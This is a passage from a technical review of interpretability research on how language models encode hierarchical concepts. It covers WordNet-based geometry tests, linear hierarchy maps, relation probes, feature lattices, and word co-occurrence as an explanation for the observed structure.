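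Researchers can add and subtract directions as vectors, so they can test whether a model's vector for "mammal" is its vector for "animal" plus something else. Swapping the two concepts changes this relation but not the Jaccard overlap between their sets of neurons. But a direction may involve thousands of neurons, so a match with WordNet doesn't show what any one of them responds to.

### A category's vector inside its members' vectors

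Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of Gemma-2B, an open model from Google. In this step the model turns its final vector $\lambda(x)$ for a text $x$ into a probability for each possible next token $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$$

Each of Gemma's 256,000 tokens has a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$, called its unembedding. These vectors are the same in every context, so the study concerns how the model arranges its output vocabulary and not what its neurons do while it reads. Park and colleagues first centred and rescaled the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening:

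$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - E[\gamma])$$

In their definition, a vector represents "animal" if adding it to the final vector makes animal words more likely but leaves everything else alone, including the odds of "dog" against "cat". It follows that all animal words must have the same dot product with the vector. The vector also shouldn't favour mammals over birds, so it must be at right angles (orthogonal) to the difference between the vectors for those two categories. For a category and its parent in the hierarchy, Park and colleagues prove that

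$$\ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}) = 0$$

Suppose "animal" is (3, 0, 0), "mammal" is (3, 2, 0) and "bird" is (3, 0, 2). Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" leaves (0, 2, 0), which is orthogonal to "animal". The "mammal" vector is therefore the "animal" vector plus a part of its own. "Mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.69 because they share the animal part. If "mammal" is treated as the parent of "animal" instead, the difference is (0, −2, 0), and its cosine with "mammal" is −0.55 rather than 0.

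To test the prediction, they counted every word below a synset as a member of its category and added plurals and capitalized forms. They kept the 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each synset, they used 70% of the words to estimate a vector on which members have similar values, far from those of other words, and tested it on the remaining 30%. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, held-out members were close to 1 and random words were close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the values for held-out members also fell to about 0.

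Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0. Categories that are close together in WordNet also tended to have similar vectors. The results were much the same for verbs and for the larger model LLaMA-3-8B.

Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the difference between "animal" and "plant" to the final vector. This addition raises the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.13 on average, but changes those of a reptile word against a mammal word by only −0.06. The second average has a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for many individual reptile–mammal pairs change by a factor of three or more. The calculation uses only the fixed token vectors, so its result is the same for every text and doesn't test how the model behaves when it writes.

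If a model fit this theory perfectly, "penguin" would be exactly as much a bird as "robin", which would conflict with human psychology. Park and colleagues predict some spread around the common value in real models. Testing whether that spread follows typicality would require data other than WordNet.

### Is the geometry trivial?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same geometry would appear almost anywhere. They repeated the analysis with emotions, with nonsense categories that put "toaster" and "penguin" together, and with the random token vectors of an untrained model, and the plots looked much like those for animals. They attribute this to whitening, which pushes the token vectors towards right angles, and to the fact that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. In a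 space with at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any made-up hierarchy would then satisfy the theorem.

Kiho Park replied that the plot for emotions didn't include an estimated vector for "joy". With that vector, the cosine between "sadness" and its difference from "joy" was 0.68, so the two were far from orthogonal. One of the published paper's two controls also replaces each parent with a random category, and the cosine is then far from 0.

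This control shows less than it seems to. Two unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles give a cosine of −0.71 in the test, so the control comes out far from 0 even if nearly all vectors are orthogonal. But the same calculation counts against the simplest version of the objection, because a value near 0 requires the child's vector to contain the parent's in full, which isn't true of two unrelated vectors.

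The more serious problem is that the child's words are also among the parent's words. Suppose the token vectors are all orthogonal with length $L$, and that a category's vector is the average over its words. If the parent has $N$ words, then

$$\ell_{\text{child}} \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}} = \frac{L^2}{N} = \ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}}$$

and the difference is orthogonal to the parent whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues found the same in their second control, which shuffles the token vectors. The cosines stayed near 0 although the categories had become meaningless.

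They therefore re-estimated every vector from 70% of its words, drawn separately for parent and child. The shuffled cosines moved to around −0.2, while the original ones stayed near 0. Chance alone would move a cosine by only about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so the gap is real. The words of a WordNet category therefore share something that a sample of them is enough to recover. But the two samples still have about half of the child's words in common. A cleaner test would estimate "animal" from birds, fish and insects only, and check whether the vector for "mammal" contains it.

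The result also depends on whitening, because without it the cosines are not close to 0. Park and colleagues can justify whitening only for the final layer and leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers another account, in which hierarchical geometry doesn't require exactly orthogonal directions.

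These vectors could be used to measure how far the neurons shared by "dog" and "cat" push the output towards animal words in general, since an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. If the shared neurons push it no further than other "dog" neurons do, it would be harder to call them neurons for animals.

### Maps from narrower to broader concepts

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) examines the middle layers instead of the output vocabulary, which allows it to include names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". The data cover locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. The organisms come from Park and colleagues but are sorted by biological taxonomy, so they don't test WordNet's own links. The locations are also related by part rather than by kind, since Osaka is part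 of Japan.

They approximate the step from a narrower concept $s$ to a broader one $o$ with a linear map, $o \approx Ws + b$. To estimate $W$, they measure how small changes in the vector for "Osaka" in one layer affect the model's computation of "Japan" in a later layer, and average this over eight examples. They then run the map backwards to find a direction for each broader concept $c$:

$$v_c \propto \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} W^{\dagger}(o_i - b)$$

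Here $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$, and the sum covers the $n_c$ examples that belong to $c$. Each domain and each level of the hierarchy has its own map.

The accuracy test checked whether the direction that best matches a concept's vector belongs to its true parent. The causal test involved subtracting one parent's direction, adding another's, and checking whether the model then preferred the new parent. For example, this edit made the model prefer "soccer player" to "baseball player" for Hank Aaron, but failed to make it prefer "tennis player" to "basketball player" for LeBron James.

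The researchers tested the maps on items from branches they hadn't used to learn the maps. For instance, they tested maps learned from Europe, the Americas and Oceania on Asia and Africa. The table gives results for two of the five domains, on items that all four models answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

| Model | Layers of the map | Organisms: accuracy | Organisms: successful changes | Locations: accuracy | Locations: successful changes |
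|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 to 15 of 28 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 to 21 of 32 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 to 27 of 36 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 25 to 28 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

For organisms, the largest model's accuracy is about the same as Qwen3 8B's, but only 12% of the attempts to change its answers succeeded. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's answers may not be linear. The maps are still better than simple averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps reached an accuracy of 0.72 for organisms and changed 57% of the answers, while averaging the vectors of a category's members reached 0.44 and changed 18%.

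A map learned in one domain was often still fairly accurate in another, but its directions mostly no longer changed the model's answers. For some pairs of domains, they almost never did. The map may stay accurate because the vector for "dolphin" already resembles the one for "mammal", and many different maps would preserve that resemblance. The accuracy would then be evidence that the two concepts are related, but not that the model has a general representation of "is a kind of".

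Sakata and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own subspace of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose vectors have 3,072 to 5,120 entries, and that the hierarchies have a similar shape in all of these subspaces. To compare the shapes, they measured how the points in each domain cluster and form loops. The average distance on this measure was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. Some of this gap may come from a difference in processing, because the vectors for the hierarchies had passed through the learned maps, while those for the nouns came straight from the model.

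The evidence for separate subspaces is stronger because it includes the failed interventions. It suggests that the neurons "dog" shares with "cat" should overlap little with those "jacket" shares with "shirt", even if both pairs are equally good examples of their categories.

### Which concept is the broader one

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested direction with pairs of words from WordNet. They drew 1,000 pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into three sentences such as "The word A relates to B". They trained a linear probe to recognize the relation from the average activations over the sentence. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. The table gives the accuracy in the best layer for each relation. Guessing among the five classes would give 0.20.

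| Relation | Example | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | happy, joyful | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonymy | happy, sad | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hypernymy | dog, animal | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponymy | dog, beagle | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| None | dog, table | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The reversal test swaps the two words and reverses the correct answer. "The word dog relates to animal" is hypernymy because the later word is broader, so "The word animal relates to dog" is hyponymy.

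| Pairs | Model | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | Pythia 70M | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Hypernymy | GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Hypernymy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | Pythia 70M | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Hyponymy | GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Hyponymy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.65 |

A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer for both orders of a pair and be right for at most one, so its two accuracies could add up to no more than 1. For Llama they add up to 1.69 and 1.54, clear evidence that its activations carry information about direction. For the hyponymy pairs in Pythia 70M, the sum is only 1.10, and even this small excess over 1 may not mean much because the best layer often differed between the two orders. Pythia 70M is also the smallest model in the study of expert neurons.

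Diera and Scherp conclude that the models favour hypernymy and don't represent the two directions equally well. But reversing a hyponymy pair makes hypernymy the correct answer, so the large drop may instead mean that the probe often fails to recognize hypernymy in new pairs. The paper's examples are also inconsistent about which word order is called hypernymy, which is another reason not to rely on the names.

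A probe could also pass the reversal test without any representation of the fact that dogs are animals, by detecting only that the two words are related and that one is more general. Pairs such as "vehicle" and "driver" would help test for this, because the words are related and differ in generality, but a driver isn't a kind of vehicle.

### Changing the features behind the probe

Diera and Scherp next tested whether a few sparse autoencoder features carry these relations. They ranked the features by their weight in a probe and selected 256 of 32,768 for Llama (296 for the two smaller models). They added these features to sentences about unrelated words or set them to zero in sentences where the relation held.

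In Llama, adding the features for hypernymy raised the share of sentences that the probe classified as hypernymy by 69 percentage points. The corresponding increase for hyponymy was 75 points. Removing the features caused 35% of all hypernymy sentences and 41% of all hyponymy sentences to lose their correct label. The two relations differed more in the probe's margin, which measures how far the correct relation scored above its strongest competitor. The margin fell by 0.18 standardized units for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy. Diera and Scherp infer that many features carry hypernymy redundantly, while hyponymy depends on a more compact set.

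In GPT-2, adding the features changed the classification by at most 9 points for any relation. In Pythia, the effects were somewhat larger but unstable. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect of the chosen ones.

Diera and Scherp acknowledge that all of these effects are on the probe, not on the text the model writes. They chose the features because they have large weights in the probe, so changing them would be expected to move the probe's output further than changing random ones. Effects on a probe can be misleading, as in Harada and Hamada's experiment on personality traits, where changes that redirected a probe had almost no effect on the model's own answers.

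### Inclusion between features

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, start from the features instead of a human hierarchy. They treat a feature, which they call a neuron, as the set of tokens on which it is active. Feature A is below feature B if B is active on most of A's tokens. They arrange these sets in a lattice, an order in which any two members have a largest member included in both and a smallest member that includes both.

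Their mathematics helps settle which way neuron sets should nest. Let $f(A)$ be the set of all neurons that are active on every example in $A$. A neuron that is active on all animals is also active on all dogs, so

$$\text{dogs} \subseteq \text{animals} \;\Rightarrow\; f(\text{animals}) \subseteq f(\text{dogs})$$

The narrower concept has the larger set. This is true of any network, even an untrained one, so it wouldn't show that the model had learned a taxonomy. The pattern need not hold for expert neurons, because a neuron can pass the threshold for "animal" while failing to respond to many dogs.

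Zhang and colleagues tested how often inclusion between features means "is a kind of". They used 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and about 169,000 tokens. For each feature, they found the smallest other feature that was active on at least 70% of the first one's tokens. A language model then wrote a rule for each feature in the pair. A pair passed if, on new tokens, the broader feature's rule accepted the narrower feature's tokens and the narrower feature's rule rejected the rest of the broader feature's tokens.

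| Share of tokens on which the broader feature is active | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1 to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

Features for Reuters and CNN, for example, were below one for news media. No pair passed when the researchers replaced the broader feature with a random one of the same size. But for 87% of the features that were below another, a broader feature was active on more than 10% of tokens. If the tested pairs are representative, only about 7 to 12% of all inclusions are real semantic hierarchies. The rest arise mostly because a very active feature covers a large part of the tokens on which almost any other feature is active. The measure of hierarchy in the Pythia study has a similar weakness, since it depends on the size of the category word's set.

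The researchers also went in the other direction, from human concepts to features. They grouped tokens by their first letters because these groups nest exactly. For example, every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each group, they took the smallest feature active on at least 70% of its tokens. Only 0.8% of the 58,104 nested pairs of groups produced two properly nested features. Many pairs produced the same feature for both groups, and others produced two features, neither of which contained the other. Similarly, there were features for weekdays, but they were not nested inside the feature for time.

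### From a description back to a feature

Researchers often describe a feature in words and treat the description as its concept. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the feature can be recovered from the description. A language model wrote a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% passed a test on new tokens.

They also studied 120 pairs of features that are often active together. For 37 pairs, a rule described the shared tokens well. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and a feature for verbs of sorting were both active on verbs for adding, inserting and deleting. For each of the 37 rules, the researchers collected all the tokens it accepts and looked for the smallest feature that covers at least 70% of them. In 24 cases this was a third, much larger feature. A language model judged 23 of these and found 12 unrelated in meaning. For instance, a rule for farming terms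 led to a feature for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

This happens because the description is broader than the tokens it came from. The two features in a pair were active together on a median of 110 tokens, but a description such as "farming terms" also covers many other tokens. Few features covered 70% of such a mixed group. Those that did were large, active on a median of 9,798 tokens, and on average only 19% of those tokens fitted the description.

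The result also depends on how researchers look for the feature. In a similar test with first-letter rules, the search recovered the original feature in 26% of cases when the researchers took the smallest feature with enough coverage, and in 66% when they took the one with the best balance of precision and recall. Expert neurons may avoid some of the problem because average precision penalizes a neuron that is highly active on other concepts. But a WordNet definition is also a description, and the neurons that respond to sentences written from it don't necessarily represent the category the lexicographers had in mind.

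### Objections to WordNet as a standard

The most general objection is that WordNet records lexicographers' decisions, not how people categorize. WordNet divides animals into groups such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", so to illustrate their theory, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 produce word lists for familiar categories such as "fish" and "insect" and checked them by hand. Sakata and colleagues likewise had GPT-5 suggest people and organizations because knowledge bases sometimes use category names that hardly anyone says.

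WordNet's links are mostly true, and many people would agree that an owl is a vertebrate if asked. So WordNet is arguably a reasonable standard for what a model has learned about the world, but a poor one for how people group things without being asked. Its definitions and links are also public, so a model may have been trained on them, and a match could partly reflect knowledge of WordNet itself.

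In 2001, the ontologists Gangemi, Guarino and Oltramari found that WordNet's upper levels mixed up kinds with individuals and with roles. For example, "person" is a kind, but "student" is a role, because someone can stop being a student without ceasing to exist. Later versions of WordNet address part of this criticism by marking individuals, such as particular cities, separately.

A problem with a few very general synsets can matter even in a test of hundreds, because Park and colleagues kept only synsets with at least 50 words in the vocabulary, which favours general ones. The 593 noun synsets they kept are less than 1% of WordNet's noun meanings. The tree they show below "animal" has 14 categories, including "even-toed ungulate" and "gallinaceous bird" but none called "dog" or "cat". The test therefore provides little evidence about the basic level, which people use most often to name things.

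Multiple parents are less of a concern. Park and colleagues used only one parent for each synset, so "dog" would count as a canine or a domestic animal but not both. Most noun synsets have a single parent, so this choice can't affect much of the result. The theory could also allow for two parents, because one vector can contain two others.

WordNet's fine distinctions between senses cause more trouble, because both Park and colleagues and Diera and Scherp work with words rather than senses. The token "horse" has one unembedding, but it belongs to the categories for animals, gymnastic equipment and chess pieces. Mixing senses mostly adds noise and should weaken a match with WordNet, so it is unlikely to explain a strong one. It does make a weak match harder to interpret, because the model may represent the animal well and the chess piece hardly at all.

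WordNet also covers only English, which Diera and Scherp list as a limitation. Other languages categorize some things differently, and a multilingual model's categories may not match English ones.

To tell whether a model follows lexicographers or ordinary speakers, researchers would need cases where the two disagree. Sakata and colleagues may have found one in Llama 3.1 8B, where their maps correctly assigned dolphins to the cetaceans but then wrongly assigned cetaceans to the fish. The researchers kept only relations that the model got right in the multiple-choice test, so it had chosen "mammal" there.

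## Word co-occurrence as an explanation of the match

A model's concepts could match WordNet or human judgments simply because related words appear together in text. Writers often mention dogs and cats in the same sentence, and use both words near "fur" and "vet". In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (May 2026), Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart argue that co-occurrence is enough to produce the hierarchy of concepts in language models. They observe that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often. Co-occurrence also determines the vectors of simple word-embedding models such as word2vec, so the main axes of those vectors must separate broad categories first and narrower ones later.

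### From word counts to WordNet distances

Nava and Wyart counted how often pairs of nouns appear near each other in English Wikipedia, giving more weight to closer pairs. Because common words co-occur with almost everything, they compared each count with chance. If words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other $r_{ij}$ times as often as they would if they were unrelated, their normalized co-occurrence is

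$$M_{ij} = 2\,\frac{r_{ij} - 1}{r_{ij} + 1}$$

$M$ ranges from −2 to 2. It is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for a pair that co-occurs twice as often as that.

They then sampled pairs of words at each distance from 0 to 6 in WordNet, where the distance is the number of links between two words. The average of $M$ falls roughly exponentially:

$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235 d}$$

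Each additional link reduces the average by about 71%. The average is 0.572 for a word and its direct hypernym, which means they co-occur 80% more often than chance. It is 0.166 for two words with the same direct hypernym, which means they co-occur 18% more often than chance.

Word pairs vary widely around these averages. "Horse" and "saddle" are far apart in WordNet but surely co-occur often. The theory treats such cases as noise, although the same kind of association made "chair" and "floor" share so many units in RoBERTa.

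*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier result that word2vec and similar models learn vectors whose dot products approximate $M$ as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The axes of these vectors are therefore the eigenvectors of $M$, and those with the largest eigenvalues matter most.

### A hierarchy of four words

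Suppose that "dog" and "cat" are directly below "animal", "jacket" and "shirt" are directly below "clothes", and the two categories share a hypernym. Words in the same category are then two links apart, and words in different categories are four links apart. For the four words in this order, the fitted curve gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.967 & 0.166 & 0.014 & 0.014 \\ 0.166 & 1.967 & 0.014 & 0.014 \\ 0.014 & 0.014 & 1.967 & 0.166 \\ 0.014 & 0.014 & 0.166 & 1.967 \end{pmatrix}$$

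An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the words that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

| Pattern (dog, cat, jacket, shirt) | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | nothing | 1.967 + 0.166 + 2 × 0.014 ≈ 2.16 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | animals from clothes | 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 ≈ 2.11 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | dog from cat | 1.967 − 0.166 ≈ 1.80 |
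| 0, 0, 1, −1 | jacket from shirt | 1.967 − 0.166 ≈ 1.80 |

An embedding with only two dimensions would keep the first two patterns. "Dog" and "cat" would then share one vector, and "jacket" and "shirt" would share a different one. Distinguishing "dog" from "cat" would take another dimension.

The gap between the broad split and the fine ones is 2 × (0.166 − 0.014), or about 0.30. The broad split therefore comes first whenever words in the same category co-occur more than words in different categories. The gap is small, so a few unusual pairs could reverse the order in real text.

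Nava and Wyart prove a general version for regular hierarchies, in which every word above the lowest level has the same number of hyponyms. They assume only that $f$ is positive and falls with distance. The most important axis then has the same sign for every word. Among the axes that separate branches, the main axis for a broader split has an eigenvalue at least as large as the main axis for a narrower split. Most of WordNet is irregular, so the result holds only approximately there.

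### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled hierarchies of 15 words from WordNet, with two hyponyms below each word for three levels. They used only single words that they could assign to one sense, and skipped intermediate WordNet entries that didn't qualify. Twenty-one words, including "organism" and "cognition", had enough suitable words below them. For each of these they drew up to 5,000 hierarchies.

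They compared the first $k$ axes of the real vectors, $U_k$, with the first $k$ axes that the theory predicts, $V_k$:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U_k^\top V_k \rVert_F^2$$

This measure is 1 if the two sets of axes span the same space, and $k/15$ on average if the real axes are random. It has to compare whole sets because splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues, as in the four-word example, so any mixture of their axes fits equally well.

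The researchers computed word2vec-style vectors directly from the Wikipedia counts and took the output vectors of Gemma 2B, the model that Park and colleagues studied. Both sets of vectors matched the prediction substantially better than when they were shuffled among all the words. They also matched it better than a stricter baseline did, which kept the 15 vectors of each hierarchy but assigned them to its positions at random. With smaller hierarchies of seven words, 144 starting words qualified, and the match was better than the stricter baseline for most of them.

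The result for Gemma is limited evidence that word co-occurrence explains the match, because the predicted axes come from WordNet distances and the fitted curve, not from the co-occurrence counts for the particular words. The test shows that Gemma's vectors become less similar as words get farther apart in WordNet, which a dedicated mechanism for categories could also produce. It would be stronger evidence if Gemma's vectors departed from WordNet in the same places as the word counts do, for example if "horse" were closer to "saddle" than their WordNet distance predicts.

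Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test of whether the difference between a category's vector and its parent's is orthogonal to the parent's vector. They used artificial vectors calculated from the fitted curve instead of vectors from a language model. The cosines were again close to but not exactly 0, and they moved away from 0 when the researchers shuffled the parents or the vectors. Here, too, the hierarchy was already in the input, because the artificial vectors depend on WordNet distances. A steady decline in similarity with distance is enough to produce the pattern, so orthogonality alone is not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

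### From output vectors to shared neurons

Nava and Wyart tested activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, giving the models each word on its own. The match was above the baselines but much weaker than for the output vectors. Applying the theory to the expert neurons in Pythia is an inference, because those neurons are also inside the model and Nava and Wyart didn't study neurons.

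This inference is harder to make because the theory predicts only the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Rotating the whole space preserves both but can change which neurons two words share. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no active neuron in common. After a rotation by 45 degrees they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are still at right angles, but both words now activate the second neuron. To predict shared neurons, a theory would have to explain how the nonlinear function in the MLP blocks influences which axes the model uses.

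Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, come somewhat closer to explaining shared units. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in a passage. Words that often appear together received similar directions, because each could then help to reconstruct the other. For example, "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The words formed clusters by meaning when the network had only 200 hidden units for 10,000 words. The clusters were weaker with 800 units, but returned when training also penalized large weights. However, the hidden units in these networks have no nonlinear function, so the networks would work just as well if the hidden space were rotated.

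Earlier evidence also suggests that correlations influence which concepts share a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks give correlated features separate directions when they can, but place them close together when they have too few dimensions. If Pythia does the same, "dog" and "cat" could share neurons because the words co-occur and the model has a limited number of neurons, rather than because it has a neuron for animals in general.

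One result from Pythia doesn't fit a simple extension of the theory. Skipping terms of several words such as "wheeled vehicle", as Nava and Wyart do, puts "bicycle" and "motorcycle" each one link from "vehicle" and two links from each other. The fitted curve gives 0.572 for the category and its member but only 0.166 for the two members. But in Pythia, "bicycle" and "motorcycle" share more neurons with each other than either does with "vehicle". This doesn't refute a co-occurrence account, because the real counts for these words may differ from the average and Jaccard overlap also depends on the sizes of the sets. It does show that the average curve can't be used in place of the actual counts.

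There is also no theory that connects co-occurrence to the training of a transformer. Word2vec learns from pairs of words, while a transformer predicts the next token from a long context. Most long contexts occur only once, so two contexts rarely share a next token that would make the model treat them as similar. The conference paper *Beyond Co-occurence* studied this problem in a controlled setting where every input had its own label. Inputs with shared attributes still clustered early in training, although the clusters later disappeared if the model had enough capacity and time. Some structure can therefore arise without any overlap in what the model has to predict.

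### How to test the explanation

The easiest test would use an existing model, Pythia, whose developers disclosed its training text. Researchers could compute $M$ for every pair of words in the neuron studies, then compare pairs that co-occur equally often but differ in whether both words belong to the same category, such as "dog" and "cat" versus "dog" and "leash". If the same-category pairs shared more neurons, direct co-occurrence wouldn't fully explain the match.

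The pairs should also be equally similar in word2vec, because two words can be alike without appearing together. "Apple" and "pear", for instance, both appear near "juicy". The vectors capture both shared neighbours and direct co-occurrence. The best static vectors of Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski match the MEN ratings about as well as Pythia's expert neurons do, so this is already a strong baseline for those ratings.

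Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, makes the same kind of comparison for other properties that researchers have read from models' activations. Averaged static word vectors accounted for roughly half of the variation in the coordinates of places (an $R^2$ of 0.47 to 0.57 for two common sets of vectors), compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. Static vectors also identified which of twelve emotions a character felt in 41 to 51% of stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. The model that wrote the stories was instructed not to name the emotion, which removed the emotion words but not the vocabulary that goes with them. Similarly, removing "animal" from Pythia's probe sentences would leave related words such as "fur" and "vet".

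Training models on altered text would be a stronger test, but small alterations may have little effect. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia matrix and computed new vectors. The months still formed a circle in calendar order, because the use of many other words, such as "ski" and "hurricane", also depends on the season. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports similar robustness for analogies such as "king is to man as queen is to woman". So deleting every sentence that mentions both dogs and cats would probably leave their similarity largely intact.

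An invented word would avoid this problem. Researchers could replace "shirt" with "zib" in half of the sentences that contain it, add a few sentences stating that a zib is an animal, and train a small model on the result. "Zib" would then appear in the same contexts as a word for clothing but be described as an animal. If its expert neurons overlapped mainly with those for "jacket", context would matter more than the stated category. The probe sentences would have to be neutral, since sentences about wearing a zib would activate neurons for clothes anyway.

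A second experiment could shuffle the words within short stretches of the training text. This would roughly preserve which words appear near each other but scramble statements such as "a dog is an animal". If a model trained on the shuffled text showed the same overlaps, co-occurrence would be enough to produce them.

### What a statistical origin implies

The categories in a model would still be real even if they came from word co-occurrence. People write about dogs and cats together because the animals are alike and play similar parts in people's lives. A model that learns from these patterns learns something about human concepts, and indirectly about the animals. Nava and Wyart also describe the hierarchical geometry as real and robust.

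People may also learn some of their categories from the statistics of language. *Experience and maturation* (Savic, Unger and Sloutsky, 2023) proposes that children could learn associations from words that occur together, such as "juicy" and "apple", and categories from words that share neighbours, such as "apple" and "pear". The review *The emergence of richly organized semantic knowledge from simple statistics* (Unger and Fisher, 2021) discusses how such regularities could build organized knowledge.

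There is even a mathematical theory of human development with the same order of splits. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a simple network that learns the properties of things, such as that a canary can fly. The time it takes to learn a distinction is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s} \ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

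where $s$ is the strength of the distinction in the data, $\epsilon$ is a small starting value and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. Plants and animals differ in more of their properties than birds and fish do, so the network separates them first. Children also generally learn broader distinctions before finer ones.

A similar order of splits is weak evidence that a model came to its categories as people do. The network of Saxe and colleagues learns from the properties of things, not from which words appear near each other, and children see and touch dogs as well as hear about them. The co-occurrence curve also treats every link in WordNet alike, so it doesn't single out the basic level, at which people usually name things.

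The co-occurrence account also weakens the claim that models have a mechanism specifically for categories. If ordinary word statistics produce the same geometry, finding that geometry isn't enough to establish such a mechanism. A model might still have one, since it could first learn the structure from co-occurrence and later use it for reasoning.

There is some behavioural evidence that models use more than similarity when they infer properties. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) tested whether four models extend a new property from one category to another, for instance from birds to robins. The models did so more often when the first category included the second, and also when the two were more similar. The paper concludes that both category inclusion and similarity are needed to explain the models' answers.

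Researchers have to remove a structure and see what fails to show that a model relies on it. Prieto and colleagues did this with a network that learned the relative positions of US cities from data in which no cities were correlated. The network had developed a map because the task required one. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions. A comparable test in Pythia would remove the neurons that many animal concepts share and check whether the model lost the ability to tell that an owl is an animal but kept its other knowledge about owls.
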